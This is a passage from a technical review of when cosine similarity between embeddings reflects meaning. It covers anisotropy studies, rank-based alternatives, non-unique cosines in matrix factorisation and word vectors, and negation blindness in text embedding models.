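Embedding models trained for similarity might not have this problem. Parupudi (2026), in *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings*, compared 19 models to test when cosine similarity is a poor choice. Ten are embedding models with contrastive training. The other nine are ordinary language models, whose hidden states Parupudi turned into embeddings by averaging them or taking the last token's. The models have between 22 million and 7 billion parameters.

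Parupudi compared every model's embeddings using 19 similarity measures, none of which needs fitting to data. They include cosine similarity, straight-line distance, Manhattan distance (the sum of the absolute differences between two vectors' entries) and the rank-based Spearman correlation between two vectors' entries. Three of the seven datasets, including STS-B, have graded similarity ratings, two label pairs as paraphrases or not, and two label whether one sentence follows from another. A measure's score is the Spearman correlation between its similarities and these ratings or labels.

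Parupudi described each model's geometry by computing the variance of each dimension over all the texts and dividing the largest variance by the total. If 768 dimensions varied equally, each would account for 0.13 percent of the total variance. Parupudi classifies a model as anisotropic if one dimension accounts for more than 1 percent, and as well spread otherwise. Nine models are anisotropic by this definition.

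In the ten well-spread models, cosine similarity scored 0.602 on average, and the best alternative added 0.001. In the nine anisotropic models, cosine similarity scored only 0.324, and the best alternative added 0.055. Picking the best of several measures for each model and dataset inflates this gain, but only slightly, since the rank-based measure alone added 0.053.

On STS-B, the best alternative to cosine similarity raised the anisotropic models' score from 0.479 to about 0.57, still well below the 0.857 that the well-spread models scored with plain cosine similarity.

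The share of variance in the largest dimension predicts the size of the gain well, with a rank correlation of 0.86 across the 19 models. The linear correlation is 0.95, but it falls to 0.91 without GPT-2. Because several of the models are closely related, Parupudi also averaged the results within 11 model families, which gave a rank correlation of 0.91.

In GPT-2, the most extreme case, one dimension holds 41 percent of the variance, and two random sentences have an average cosine similarity of 0.996. GPT-2 also gains more from the best alternative than any other model does, at 0.148.

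| Model | Contrastive training | Average cosine of random pairs | Variance in largest dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | no | 0.996 | 41.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | no | 0.572 | 15.0% |
| RoBERTa | no | 0.954 | 8.4% |
| Mistral-7B | no | 0.466 | 3.2% |
| E5-Mistral-7B | yes | 0.406 | 2.6% |
| Multilingual BERT | no | 0.445 | 0.5% |
| SFR-Embedding-Mistral | yes | 0.415 | 0.5% |
| all-mpnet-base | yes | 0.016 | 0.3% |
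| E5-large | yes | 0.696 | 0.2% |

The average cosine of random pairs is a poorer guide to whether another measure will help. In the table, it is higher for E5-large than for Qwen2.5-7B, yet no other measure helps E5-large, while Qwen2.5-7B gains 0.067. E5-large has a large shared vector and no dominant dimension, like the first example at the start of this section.

Ren, Sun and Liang (2025), in *Correcting Mean Bias in Text Embeddings*, found that shared vectors are common in embedding models. For embeddings of length 1, the average cosine similarity of random pairs equals the squared length of the average embedding. That length was 0.85 in multilingual-e5-large-instruct, which implies an average similarity of about 0.72, and 0.19 in all-MiniLM-L6-v2, which implies about 0.04. In three of the five models they examined most closely, the shared vector was almost perpendicular to the leading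 direction of what remained after subtracting it, so the two conditions are separate in real models too. Removing the shared direction changed the average benchmark scores of these five models by −0.05 to 0.69 points out of 100.

### Why the training label is not enough

With two exceptions, the ordinary language models are anisotropic and the embedding models are well spread, so training alone doesn't explain the difference. E5-Mistral is anisotropic although it had contrastive training, and multilingual BERT is well spread although it had none. Other measures improve on cosine similarity for E5-Mistral but not for multilingual BERT.

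There are only two exceptions, and both are fairly close to the 1 percent line. But the models related to Mistral-7B suggest that contrastive training can flatten the variance to very different degrees. The largest dimension holds 3.2 percent of the variance in Mistral-7B, 2.6 percent in E5-Mistral and 0.5 percent in SFR-Embedding-Mistral. Measuring the geometry directly takes little effort and avoids guessing from the label.

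Size doesn't explain the split either. SFR-Embedding-Mistral gains only 0.004 from switching to another measure, while the equally large Qwen2.5-7B gains 0.067. Vector length doesn't explain it, since rescaling all vectors to length 1 changed the average gain by less than 0.001.

Other measures may simply help wherever cosine similarity does badly, and this possibility is harder to rule out. When Parupudi held the cosine score constant statistically, the linear correlation between the variance share and the gain was still 0.93. But only one model in the set is well spread and also scores poorly with cosine similarity, so the two explanations are hard to separate.

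### How ranks limit a dominant dimension

Consider three vectors with one very large entry each:

u = (100, 1, 2, 3, 4)
v = (100, 4, 3, 2, 1)
w = (50, 1, 2, 3, 4)

If the four small entries carry the meaning, w matches u exactly, while v has those entries in reverse order. But cosine similarity is 0.9990 for u and v and 0.9985 for u and w, so it ranks v as the closer match. The large entry contributes 10,000 of the 10,020 in the dot product of u and v, so the small entries hardly affect the similarity.

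The rank-based measure replaces each entry with its rank within its vector. The entries 100 and 50 both become 5. The Spearman correlation is now 1 for u and w and 0 for u and v, which correctly makes u more similar to w than to v.

Manhattan distance helps less. It is 8 between u and v and 50 between u and w, so it still wrongly ranks v as closer to u. Squaring the differences, as straight-line distance does, would make the contrast far worse (20 against 2,500). Canberra distance divides each difference by the sum of the two entries' absolute values, so no dimension can add more than 1 to the total. It is 1.6 between u and v and 0.33 between u and w, so it correctly ranks w as closer.

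Parupudi's results follow this pattern. In the anisotropic models, the rank-based measure scored 0.053 above cosine similarity, Canberra distance 0.051 above and Manhattan distance 0.028 above. Chebyshev distance, which uses only the largest difference in any one dimension, scored 0.115 below cosine similarity.

One weakness of the rank-based measure is that rotating all the vectors together can completely change the order of their entries, even though it leaves every cosine similarity unchanged. Ranks therefore help when the variance is concentrated in one or a few individual dimensions, as in GPT-2, but would help less if the dominant direction were spread across many dimensions.

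### Removing the leading directions

If dominant directions are what spoils cosine similarity, removing them should improve it. Parupudi tested this by projecting them out. For a direction d of length 1, this replaces each embedding x with

x − (x · d)d

In the earlier example with texts A, B and C, projecting out the third dimension sets it to zero. The similarity then becomes 1 for A and B and 0 for A and C, as it should.

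In the nine anisotropic models, removing one leading direction raised the average score of cosine similarity from 0.324 to 0.364. Removing ten raised it to 0.417 and shrank the advantage of the best alternative measure by 87 percent. In the ten well-spread models, removing ten directions lowered the score by 0.014, presumably because those directions carry useful information.

To test whether removing any ten directions would have the same effect, Parupudi also removed ten random ones. This reduced the alternatives' advantage in the anisotropic models only from 0.055 to 0.049. In GPT-2, removing the ten leading directions cut the advantage from 0.148 to 0.016, but it was 0.21 after removing ten random ones.

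This is good but not conclusive evidence that the leading directions cause the problem, because removing a direction also removes anything else it encodes. The experiment also suggests that repairing the vectors works better than changing the measure. Removing the directions raised the average score by 0.093, compared with 0.055 for the best alternative.

Even so, removing these dimensions closed only about a third of the original gap between the anisotropic and the well-spread models. The rest of the gap must have other causes, perhaps the lack of training for similarity.

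Adjusting more than a few directions can make embeddings worse. Full whitening, which rescales the embeddings so that they vary equally in every direction, lowered the scores of all five models Ren and colleagues tried it on, by 0.64 to 5.18 points. Embeddings vary more in some directions because those directions distinguish texts in useful ways, and whitening gives them no more weight than directions that are mostly noise.

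### A small gain on every kind of model

Parupudi's results suggest that there is almost nothing to gain from replacing cosine similarity in a well-spread model. Xinbo Ai (2026), in *Beyond Cosine Similarity*, reports consistent gains on all kinds of model with a measure called recos. Instead of dividing the dot product by the two lengths, recos divides it by the largest dot product that any reordering of the entries could produce. For a positive dot product, that means sorting both vectors from smallest to largest and multiplying them entry by entry:

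recos(x, y) = (x · y) / (sorted x · sorted y)

If the dot product is negative, one vector is sorted in descending order instead, and the denominator is the absolute value of their dot product. If the dot product is positive, recos is 1 whenever the entries of both vectors rank in the same order, even if the vectors are not proportional. One of Ai's examples compares (1, 5.5, 2, 4) with (1, 8.5, 2, 4), which have a cosine similarity of 0.98 and a recos of 1.

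Ai tested recos with 11 models on seven sets of sentence pairs with human similarity ratings. It did better than cosine similarity in 71 of the 77 combinations, tied in five and did worse in one. That is far too regular to be luck, but the average score rose only from 65.83 to 66.12 on a scale of 100. In the units of Parupudi's study, this is a gain of 0.003:

| Comparison with cosine similarity | Average gain in Spearman correlation |
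|---|---|
| Best alternative, ten well-spread models (Parupudi) | 0.001 |
| Recos, 11 models (Ai) | 0.003 |
| Best alternative, nine anisotropic models (Parupudi) | 0.055 |

Ai reports two effect sizes, which differ because they measure different things. The first, 0.835, which Ai interprets as large, reflects how consistently recos scored higher. The second, 0.027, which Ai labels negligible, compares the size of the gain with the differences in score between models and datasets, and it is the one that matters to somebody deciding whether to switch. The largest average gain for any model was 0.96 points, for a version of CLIP.

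The choice of models probably explains why the gains are so small. Ai tested static word vectors and models already trained for sentence comparison, retrieval or similar tasks. The study's "BERT", for example, is a sentence model further trained on pairs of sentences. Ai did not test raw hidden states of the GPT-2 kind, for which Parupudi found large gains. The two studies are compatible. In trained embedding models, the order of the entries may carry a little information that cosine similarity misses, but the potential gains are much larger in a badly anisotropic model.

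### Checking a model before relying on its cosines

Parupudi's diagnostic needs no human ratings. The first step is to embed a few thousand texts of the kind the study will compare, with the same pooling and the same instruction before each text. Changing the instruction can move the whole set of embeddings. In one E5 model, Ren and colleagues found that adding a classification instruction turned the average embedding by about 30 degrees.

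The next step is to compute the variance of each dimension and divide the largest by the total. The same ratio is also useful for the first leading direction, because the dominant direction may not line up with a single dimension. In Parupudi's study, this second figure predicted the gain almost as well, with a linear correlation of 0.94.

If the largest dimension holds well under 1 percent, cosine similarity is probably as good as any simple alternative. If it holds several percent, the researcher should try a rank-based measure or remove some leading directions, and check the result on pairs people rated. The 1 percent threshold is only a rough guide, based on tests of 19 models, mostly English, on short texts. The models didn't include OpenAI's text-embedding-3 or Qwen3-Embedding.

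A low share shows only that no dimension dominates. The distances may still not track meaning, and the shared vector can still make the raw values misleading. To interpret the raw values, the researcher needs to compare them with the distribution of cosine similarities for many random pairs from the same collection.

Ethayarajh points out that if random words have an average similarity of 0.99, two vectors with a similarity of 0.95 are less alike than a random pair. Similarly, a cosine of 0.8 would be extremely high in all-mpnet-base, where random pairs average 0.016, but only moderately above the average of 0.696 in E5-large. In GPT-2, where random pairs average 0.996, a pair with a cosine of 0.8 would be unusually dissimilar.

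People who use these models run into this. GiliGold posted results from multilingual-e5-large on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, under the title *cosine similarity very high for any pair of sentences*. "Glass" and "smelly" scored 0.839, and the nonsense string "ajkshdk" scored 0.824 with "here". A sentence about record company profits and one about painting a picture scored 0.748.

According to the Hugging Face page for *E5-large*, the model's scores fall between about 0.7 and 1 because its developers used a low temperature of 0.01 in contrastive training. At this temperature, the loss is already about 0.007 when a matching text is only 0.05 more similar than a mismatched one, so training does little to push unrelated texts further apart. BAAI gives the same reason on the page for its embedding model *bge-base-en* (2023), whose scores lie between about 0.6 and 1, and advises users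 to choose any threshold from the distribution of scores on their own data.

Tacheny (2026), in *What Does a Cosine of 0.8 Mean?*, found that six embedding models ranked the 1,379 test pairs of STS-B about equally well, with Spearman correlations between 0.813 and 0.864. But a cosine threshold of 0.8 accepted 17.5 percent of the pairs with one model and 84.5 percent with another. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average human rating of pairs with a cosine near 0.8 was 0.763 when one model computed the cosines and 0.189 when another did.

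One remedy is to report where a similarity falls in the reference distribution. *Taken by Surprise* (2023) does this with a "surprise score", the probability that a random item from the collection is less similar to the query than the item being scored. The score assumes that the query's similarities to the collection follow a normal distribution. If they average 0.70 with a standard deviation of 0.04, a cosine of 0.8 is 2.5 standard deviations above the average and scores 0.994.

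Such a score depends on the collection, and a high score doesn't guarantee a match. In a collection of a million texts, about 6,000 would score at least 0.994.

Where human ratings are available, a researcher can convert cosines to the human scale instead. Tacheny did this by fitting a rising curve for each model to rated pairs, which keeps the pairs in order. Among new pairs with a converted score above 0.8, people had also rated 79 to 86 percent at least 0.8, depending on the model and type of curve. With raw cosines, the figure ranged from 29 to 73 percent. On two datasets whose raters had followed different instructions, the converted values no longer matched human ratings, although they still agreed across models.

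## A trained model whose cosine similarities are not unique

Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, describe a recommendation model whose training does not determine the angles between its vectors. Infinitely many sets of vectors fit the data equally well and make the same predictions, but they give different cosine similarities. This problem is more basic than those addressed by removing a dominant direction or switching to a rank-based measure, because both methods take a model's vectors as given.

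### Two films and nineteen viewers

The model is a form of matrix factorisation, which recommender systems use to predict what people will watch or buy. The data are a table X with a row for each user and a column for each item, containing a 1 where the user has watched the item and a 0 elsewhere. The model learns two more tables, A and B, each with one row per item. An item's embedding is its row of B. A user's embedding is the sum of the rows of A for the items that user has watched. The model predicts how well an item suits a user by taking the dot product of their embeddings.

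Suppose there are two films and 19 viewers. Fifteen people have watched both films, two have watched only film 1, and two have watched only film 2. Here are two sets of vectors the model could learn:

| | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| Film 1 | (1, 1) | (2, 0.5) |
| Film 2 | (1, −1) | (2, −0.5) |
| Viewer of both films | (0.8, 0) | (0.4, 0) |
| Viewer of film 1 only | (0.4, 0.1) | (0.2, 0.2) |
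| Viewer of film 2 only | (0.4, −0.1) | (0.2, −0.2) |
| Cosine between the two films | 0 | 0.88 |
| Cosine between the two single-film viewers | 0.88 | 0 |

Both versions make the same predictions. For a viewer of film 1 only, the first version predicts 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5 for film 1 and 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3 for film 2. The second version predicts 0.2 × 2 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.5 and 0.2 × 2 − 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.3. But the cosine between the films rises from 0 to (4 − 0.25)/(4 + 0.25) = 0.88, and the cosine between the single-film viewers falls from 0.88 to 0.

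We get the second version from the first by doubling the films' first numbers and halving their second numbers, then doing the opposite to the viewers' numbers. Other multipliers work too. If we multiply the films' first numbers by s and their second numbers by t, the cosine is (s² − t²)/(s² + t²), which can be anything between −1 and 1.

### Why training does not settle the scale

Steck and colleagues consider two training objectives. The first is to minimise

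‖X − XABᵀ‖² + λ‖ABᵀ‖²

where ‖M‖² is the sum of the squared entries of a table M. The first term is the prediction error. The second is a penalty that discourages large values, and λ sets its strength. A and B appear only as the product ABᵀ. If D is a diagonal matrix that rescales the columns of A, and its inverse rescales the columns of B, then

(AD)(BD⁻¹)ᵀ = ADD⁻¹Bᵀ = ABᵀ

so the objective has the same value as before. With λ = 8, both versions of the film vectors reach its lowest possible value, and nothing in the objective favours either one. People have good reasons to use this objective, though. Steck and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which it predicted new data better than their second objective.

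The oddest case occurs when the embeddings have as many dimensions as there are items. The best product is then

ABᵀ = VGVᵀ

where V is a square matrix computed from the viewing data, whose rows have length 1 and are at right angles to one another, and G is a diagonal matrix of shrinkage factors. Since the scale is free, we can put all of G into A, which leaves B = V. The cosines between items are then the entries of VVᵀ, which is 1 for each item with itself and 0 for every other pair. Every item is similar only to itself.

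The first version of the film vectors is an example of this, apart from an overall factor that doesn't affect cosines. Its cosine of 0 is strange because 15 of each film's 17 viewers also watched the other film. Putting all of G into B instead gives the second version, with a cosine of 0.88. Splitting G evenly between the two tables gives a cosine of 0.6.

### A penalty that makes the cosines unique

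The second objective penalises the user embeddings XA and the item embeddings B separately:

‖X − XABᵀ‖² + λ(‖XA‖² + ‖B‖²)

Rescaling now changes the penalty. Suppose that in one dimension the squared user entries add up to 4, and so do the squared item entries, for a total of 8. Doubling the item entries and halving the user entries doesn't change the predictions but raises the total to 16 + 1 = 17. Each dimension has one scale that minimizes the total, where the two sums are equal. We can still rotate all the vectors together, but that doesn't change any cosine, so the cosines are unique.

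They still depend on λ, however. Applying Steck and colleagues' formula to the 19 viewers gives these cosines between the two films:

| Penalty strength λ | Cosine between the films |
|---|---|
| close to 0 | 0.60 |
| 0.5 | 0.70 |
| 1 | 0.84 |
| 1.5 | 1.00 |

The viewing data are the same in every row. Engineers usually choose λ to improve predictions, so the similarity of the films is a side effect of that choice. Steck and colleagues say it is an open question whether the unique solution gives the best similarities in practice.

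### The simulation

Steck and colleagues simulated 20,000 users and 1,000 items so that they could compare cosines with a known answer. They assigned the items at random to five clusters, made some items more popular than others, and gave each user preferences among the clusters. They learned 50-dimensional embeddings from these data. A good similarity measure should give high values to pairs of items in the same cluster and low values to pairs in different clusters.

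Steck and colleagues plotted the item–item cosines for three rescalings of the first objective's solution and for the unique solution of the second. The four plots look very different, even though the researchers avoided extreme rescalings. But they don't report a score for how well each set of cosines recovers the clusters, so we can't easily tell how much these differences matter. They also picked the three rescalings themselves, so the simulation shows which solutions the first objective allows. An ordinary training run might still tend to reach one of the better ones.

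### From recommendations to text

Steck and colleagues expect deep models to have similar or worse problems, because developers combine several kinds of penalty and may apply different ones to different layers. They have not proved this, since their proofs cover only linear matrix factorisation.

A similar proof works for static word vectors, because training them is close to matrix factorisation. Carrington, Bharath and Preston (2019) point out in *Invariance and identifiability issues for word embeddings* that word2vec and GloVe also learn two tables, one for words and one for contexts, and that their objectives depend only on the product of the two. We can therefore multiply the word vectors by any invertible matrix without changing the objective, as long as we make the opposite change to the context vectors. For vectors of 300 numbers, this leaves 45,149 independent ways to change the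 cosines.

Carrington and colleagues then reweighted the dimensions of published vectors at random and compared the resulting cosines with human similarity ratings. The scores varied widely, and the original GloVe vectors scored near the top of the range, which suggests that training doesn't arrive at a solution at random. When Carrington and colleagues chose the weights to fit the ratings, word2vec's correlation on SimLex-999 rose from 0.441 to 0.583, but this exaggerates the possible gain because they tuned 300 weights on the same word pairs they used for scoring.

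Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) show in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* that cosines between hidden states in the last layer of a language model are also not unique. The probability of the next word depends on dot products between the final hidden state and a vector for each possible word. Multiplying the word vectors by an invertible matrix and the hidden states by its inverse transpose leaves every probability unchanged but generally changes the cosines between hidden states.

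In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, Lee and Kondor (2026) prove, conversely, that if two models give identical output scores, then under mild conditions a linear map (plus a constant shift, if the output layer has one) turns one model's final hidden states into the other's. Such a map can change angles and lengths, but it turns parallelograms into parallelograms.

These results don't imply that the cosines of a real language model are random. Developers usually train with weight decay, which penalises the individual weights and so favours some scales over others, as the second objective does. The derivation also doesn't cover hidden states from earlier layers.

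Training produces one particular model, and its cosines are a fact about that model. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, accept this but argue that if the cosines can change while the model computes exactly the same function, they describe only one set of parameters. A broader conclusion would require training the model several times from different random starting points and checking that the cosines stay roughly the same.

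### Bouhsine's reply

Bouhsine (*In Defense of Cosine Similarity*, February 2026) accepted Steck and colleagues' derivation but argued that the problem comes from the training objective. If training keeps every item vector at length 1, the optimiser generally can't rescale the columns, because that would change the vectors' lengths.

Normalising the vectors after training doesn't make their cosine similarities unique, because cosine similarity already divides by length. The second version of the film vectors becomes (0.97, 0.24) and (0.97, −0.24) when rescaled to length 1, and their cosine is still 0.88.

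The argument for normalising during training is mostly right, but the published proof has a gap. Bouhsine considers a rescaling that keeps all item vectors at length 1 and shows that, for each item, the changes in its squared entries must add up to zero. Bouhsine then concludes that each change must be zero, which doesn't follow because an increase in one dimension can cancel a decrease in another.

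The two films are a counterexample. Scaled to length 1, their vectors in the first version are (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71), with a cosine of 0. Multiplying the first number in each vector by 1.22 and the second by 0.71 gives (0.87, 0.5) and (0.87, −0.5), which still have length 1 but now have a cosine of 0.5. Dividing the viewers' numbers by the same factors keeps every prediction the same.

Adding a third film at (1, 0) would rule this out, because the same rescaling would stretch its vector to a length of 1.22. The conclusion holds if the items are varied enough. Ruling out every rescaling of the columns requires at least as many suitably different items as dimensions, which is easy to satisfy.

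The requirement is stricter if we also allow rotations before and after the rescaling, as the first objective does. With k dimensions, fixing the lengths of the item vectors then determines every cosine only if there are at least k(k + 1)/2 items. Steck and colleagues' simulation used 50 dimensions, so it would have needed at least 1,275 items. It had only 1,000, so fixing those lengths alone would have left some cosines undetermined. Fixing the lengths of the user vectors too would add 20,000 conditions and probably remove the remaining freedom. Text embeddings of 768 numbers would need at least 295,296 texts, far fewer than a large training set contains.

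Bouhsine also makes a smaller mistake, stating that rescaling two item vectors preserves their dot product. The dot product of the two films is 0 in the first version but 4 − 0.25 = 3.75 in the second. Rescaling does preserve the dot product between a user and an item, because the user's vector changes in the opposite way. The mistake doesn't affect the case for normalising during training.

### Matching the distance to the training

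Bouhsine draws the general lesson from the dispute that a distance measure should match the training objective. A workable version is that any change to the vectors that leaves the objective unchanged should also leave the distance unchanged. Cosine similarity meets this condition for rotations. Under the first objective, it fails when columns are rescaled, because the similarities change but the objective doesn't. Under the second, rescaling also changes the objective, so the condition isn't violated.

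Bouhsine's own wording is stronger and partly backwards. Bouhsine writes that comparisons are meaningful "if and only if" the objective either is invariant to the changes that affect the distance or rules them out. But in Steck and colleagues' first case, cosine similarities are arbitrary because the objective is invariant to such changes. Ruling out the changes removes only this source of arbitrariness, so it doesn't guarantee that comparisons are meaningful.

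Steck and colleagues propose a remedy that needs no retraining, which is to compare users by their rows of predictions, XABᵀ. These are the same whatever the scale. The single-film viewers have predictions of (0.5, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.5), so their cosine is 0.88 in both versions.

### Which models each argument covers

Steck and colleagues' warning applies most directly to recommender systems trained on dot products with a penalty on the product alone. Carrington and colleagues' result extends it to word2vec and GloVe, and Park and colleagues' derivation extends it to the last-layer hidden states of ordinary language models. Parupudi compares 19 models, and the nine without contrastive training, such as GPT-2 and Mistral-7B, belong to this last group, though only some of them use the output layer exactly as the derivation assumes.

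Bouhsine's reply covers models whose training loss is computed from vectors of length 1. Most dedicated text embedding models are trained this way. *BiXSE* (2025), which proposes a different loss, normalises every vector before computing similarities and calls contrastive training of this kind the de facto standard for retrieval and general sentence embeddings. A recent example is the Persian search model described in *Yalda-Embedding* (2026). The model uses one network for both queries and documents, so training can't simply stretch one side and shrink the other, as it can with the separate tables A and B.

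To tell which group a model belongs to, a user has to find out how its training loss was computed. The length of the output vectors doesn't show this, because a developer can train on plain dot products and normalise the vectors afterwards.

### What a unique cosine still leaves open

Even a unique cosine can depend on things that have little to do with meaning, such as the length of the text. Liu and Shu (2026), in *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, took 20,000 comments of at least 150 words from two political forums on Reddit. They cut each comment to its first 10, 20, 40, 80 or 150 words and computed the average cosine between comments. For BGE-base, a contrastively trained embedding model, this average rose from 0.452 at 10 words to 0.612 at 150. A study that used BGE to track whether people's opinions were converging could show convergence only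 because comments were getting longer.

Some of the rise might be genuine, because 150 words usually reveal that a comment is about politics and ten words may not. But all-mpnet-base-v2, another contrastively trained model, stayed between 0.125 and 0.151 on the same excerpts. If the excerpts became much more alike as they got longer, its cosines should have risen too.

Zimmermann, Sharma and colleagues (2021) make the best theoretical case for treating cosine similarity as more than a by-product of training, in *Contrastive Learning Inverts the Data Generating Process*. They assume that each observation comes from a few hidden factors, such as the position, colour and lighting of an object in an image, that these factors are spread evenly over a sphere, and that matching pairs differ by small random amounts, equally in all directions. Under these conditions, and with unlimited data, contrastive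 training on vectors of length 1 recovers the factors up to a rotation. The cosine between two embeddings then equals the cosine between the factors behind them. In their experiments, recovery worked fairly well even when some assumptions were false.

The assumption about matching pairs is the hardest to defend. In *InfoNCE* (2024), Rusak, Reizinger and colleagues point out that real pairs differ much more in some factors than in others. Developers of image models often make a pair by cropping and recolouring one picture, which changes position and colour a lot but not the object. Standard contrastive training then tends to lose the factors that vary most within pairs. A modified loss recovered more of them, but the embeddings were worse for classifying images.

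The same reasoning should apply to text, although Rusak and colleagues tested only simulated data and images. If the paired texts share a topic but often differ in tone, training does little to preserve tone in the embeddings. Even if the cosines are unique, two texts with the same topic and very different tones could still have a cosine similarity close to 1.

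## Opposite statements that score as similar

A statement and its negation share a topic and usually almost all their words but make opposite claims, so they can be used to test whether cosine similarity reflects what a sentence asserts. The tester compares a reference sentence, such as "The museum is open on Mondays", with a paraphrase in different words ("You can visit the galleries at the start of the week") and a negation in nearly the same words ("The museum is not open on Mondays"). If the embeddings track what the sentences assert, the paraphrase should be closer to the reference. A model can't pass this test by counting shared words, as it could with the four-sentence "chair" check, because the negation shares more words with the reference than the paraphrase does.

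### Negations that score above paraphrases

Researchers had known for years that BERT and similar models handle negation badly, but popular benchmarks had left unclear whether newer general-purpose embedding models do better. Cao (2025) examined this in *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings* and found that the newer models often treat a text and its negation as similar, a weakness known as negation blindness.

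Truong, Verspoor and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations*, give an example with the reference sentence "Global warming is real". The table shows its cosine similarity to three other sentences, first in all-mpnet-base-v2 (MPNet for short) and then in HedgeMPNet, a version they retrained to handle negation:

| Sentence | MPNet | HedgeMPNet |
|---|---|---|
| "There is no doubt that global warming is real." | 0.78 | 0.85 |
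| A sentence saying that the evidence is too weak to call global warming real | 0.72 | 0.58 |
| "Global warming is a hoax." | 0.81 | 0.39 |

Random pairs have an average cosine near 0 in MPNet, so all three of its scores are very high. The "hoax" sentence scores highest, although it contradicts the reference. Shared words alone don't explain this, because the "hoax" sentence contains only three of the reference's four words, while the "no doubt" sentence contains all four. The "hoax" sentence is closer to the reference in length and structure, which may have raised its score.

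Kersting, Castelli and colleagues (2026), in *Text Corpora as Concept Fields*, report a similar case with SONAR, a sentence embedding model. Their reference is a 44-word sentence stating that additional funding "may be available" for some grants. Changing this to "may very well be available" gave a cosine similarity of 0.96 to the reference, while changing it to "may not be available" gave 0.98, so the negated version scored as more similar than the version that agrees with the reference.

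This example is weaker than it seems, partly because the agreeing version adds two words and the negated one adds only one. The word "may" also lets both sentences be true at once, since funding that may be available may also not be available. A cosine of 0.98 would be harder to defend if the sentences said "will" and "will not".

### Separating wording from meaning

The usual test uses statements with similar wording but opposite meanings, so a failure could have two causes. The embeddings might contain no information about negation, or they might contain some but wording has a larger effect on the similarity score.

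Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, separated word overlap from meaning. Naturally written reversals had a word overlap of about 0.72 with the reference text, where 1 means identical vocabulary, while full rewrites that kept the meaning had an overlap of about 0.06. Frias therefore used 20 reference texts with four kinds of variant each: agreement in similar words, agreement in different words, reversal in similar words and reversal in different words.

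The score is the probability that a randomly chosen agreeing text is closer to its reference than a randomly chosen reversal, so guessing gives 0.5. Frias tested nine model set-ups on two tasks. When the reversals used similar words to the reference and the agreeing texts used different ones, as in the usual test, the score was exactly 0 in 13 of the 18 combinations and at most 0.04 in the rest, which means the reversals were almost always closer.

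When Frias compared reversals and paraphrases with the same high word overlap, the two best models, BGE and mxbai, scored between 0.79 and 0.90. These models do respond to a reversal, but in the usual test the difference in wording hides this response. Other set-ups stayed near chance even with balanced overlap. Each task had only ten references, and the 95 percent confidence interval for the best score runs from 0.73 to 1.00.

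### Why "not" has so little effect

Two vectors of length 1 at a distance d from each other have a cosine similarity of 1 − d²/2, so a moderate shift lowers the similarity only slightly. *Similarity Is Not Logic* (2026) measured the shift caused by "not" in the text embeddings of vision-language models, which match captions with pictures. The difference between the embeddings of "not X" and "X" was 31 percent as long as an embedding. If both vectors have length 1, their cosine similarity is still 1 − 0.31²/2 ≈ 0.95.

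"Not" also moved the embeddings in roughly the same direction whatever it negated. The shifts for different concepts had an average cosine similarity of 0.62 with one another. This direction was somewhat useful for ranking images, placing those without the concept above those with it about 70 percent of the time.

A paraphrase changes many words and can move the vector further than adding a single "not" does. *The Sound of Absence* (2026) found that, in two models that match descriptions with sounds, a negated description was at least as close to its affirmative version as to a paraphrase with the same meaning. In one model, WAVE-7B, switching between affirming and negating a sound changed the embedding only 12 percent as much as naming a different sound. Changing which of the mentioned sounds was negated also had little effect. The embeddings mostly reflected which sounds the text mentioned.

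Training does little to separate opposite statements. Truong and colleagues trace the problem to the principle that words in similar contexts get similar vectors, which works badly for opposites because "hot" and "cold" occur in much the same sentences. Contrastive training doesn't necessarily correct this. If the mismatched texts in a batch are chosen at random, most are about other topics, and the model can find the right match by topic alone. It needs to attend to "not" only if the batch includes a text on the same topic that makes the opposite claim.

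Training on search data can even reward a model for ignoring the difference between opposite statements. A passage arguing that coffee harms the heart and one arguing that it doesn't are both good matches for the query "Is coffee bad for the heart?" But a program that looks for contradictions needs these passages to be far apart. Cao notes that different tasks need different trade-offs between topic and negation, and a general-purpose model has to serve all of them with one vector per passage.

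### Retraining with negated and hedged sentences

To build HedgeMPNet, Truong and colleagues had GPT-3.5 write four negated and two hedged versions of each of about 31,000 sentences. The negated versions used devices such as "not", "no", prefixes like "un-" and antonyms, and the hedged versions used phrases such as "probably" or "it is unclear if". The team combined these into 248,000 triples, each with an original, a hedged version and a negated version. Contrastive training then moved the original's embedding towards that of the hedged version and away from that of the negated one, on the assumption that "I will go to school" is closer in meaning to "I will probably go to school" than to "I will not go to school".

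The results were much better on tests of negation and worse on several ordinary tasks:

| Test | MPNet | HedgeMPNet |
|---|---|---|
| NevIR: search queries that differ by a negation | 8.1 | 40.6 |
| ExcluIR: queries that exclude something | 69.3 | 73.1 |
| Cannot: rated sentence pairs, many with negation | 34.9 | 55.7 |
| M3: altered statements from medical papers | 16.2 | 47.3 |
| General classification | 65.1 | 69.7 |
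| General sentence similarity | 80.3 | 77.5 |
| General clustering | 43.7 | 36.9 |
| General retrieval | 43.1 | 35.8 |

NevIR pairs two contrasting queries with two documents, and a model gets credit only if it ranks the documents correctly for both queries. Random guessing scores 25 percent. MPNet scored far lower, at 8.1 percent, probably because it usually put the same document first for both queries. HedgeMPNet scored 40.6 percent, a large improvement, but still failed on most items. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a much larger language model that reads the query and both documents together, scored 74.0 percent without special training.

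The average across all 56 general datasets fell only from 58.8 to 57.1, because gains in classification partly offset losses of about seven points each in clustering and retrieval. Truong and colleagues attribute some of the gains to sentiment datasets, where people often express dislike through negation.

The drop in retrieval scores seems to come from training on the negated sentences. On a smaller set of benchmarks, training only on negations cut the retrieval score from 48.5 to 30.9, while training only on hedges gave 48.8. But the hedges alone didn't improve the average score on negation. Pushing a sentence away from its opposite may also push it away from other texts on the same topic, which are the texts a search engine needs to find.

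### From negation to stance

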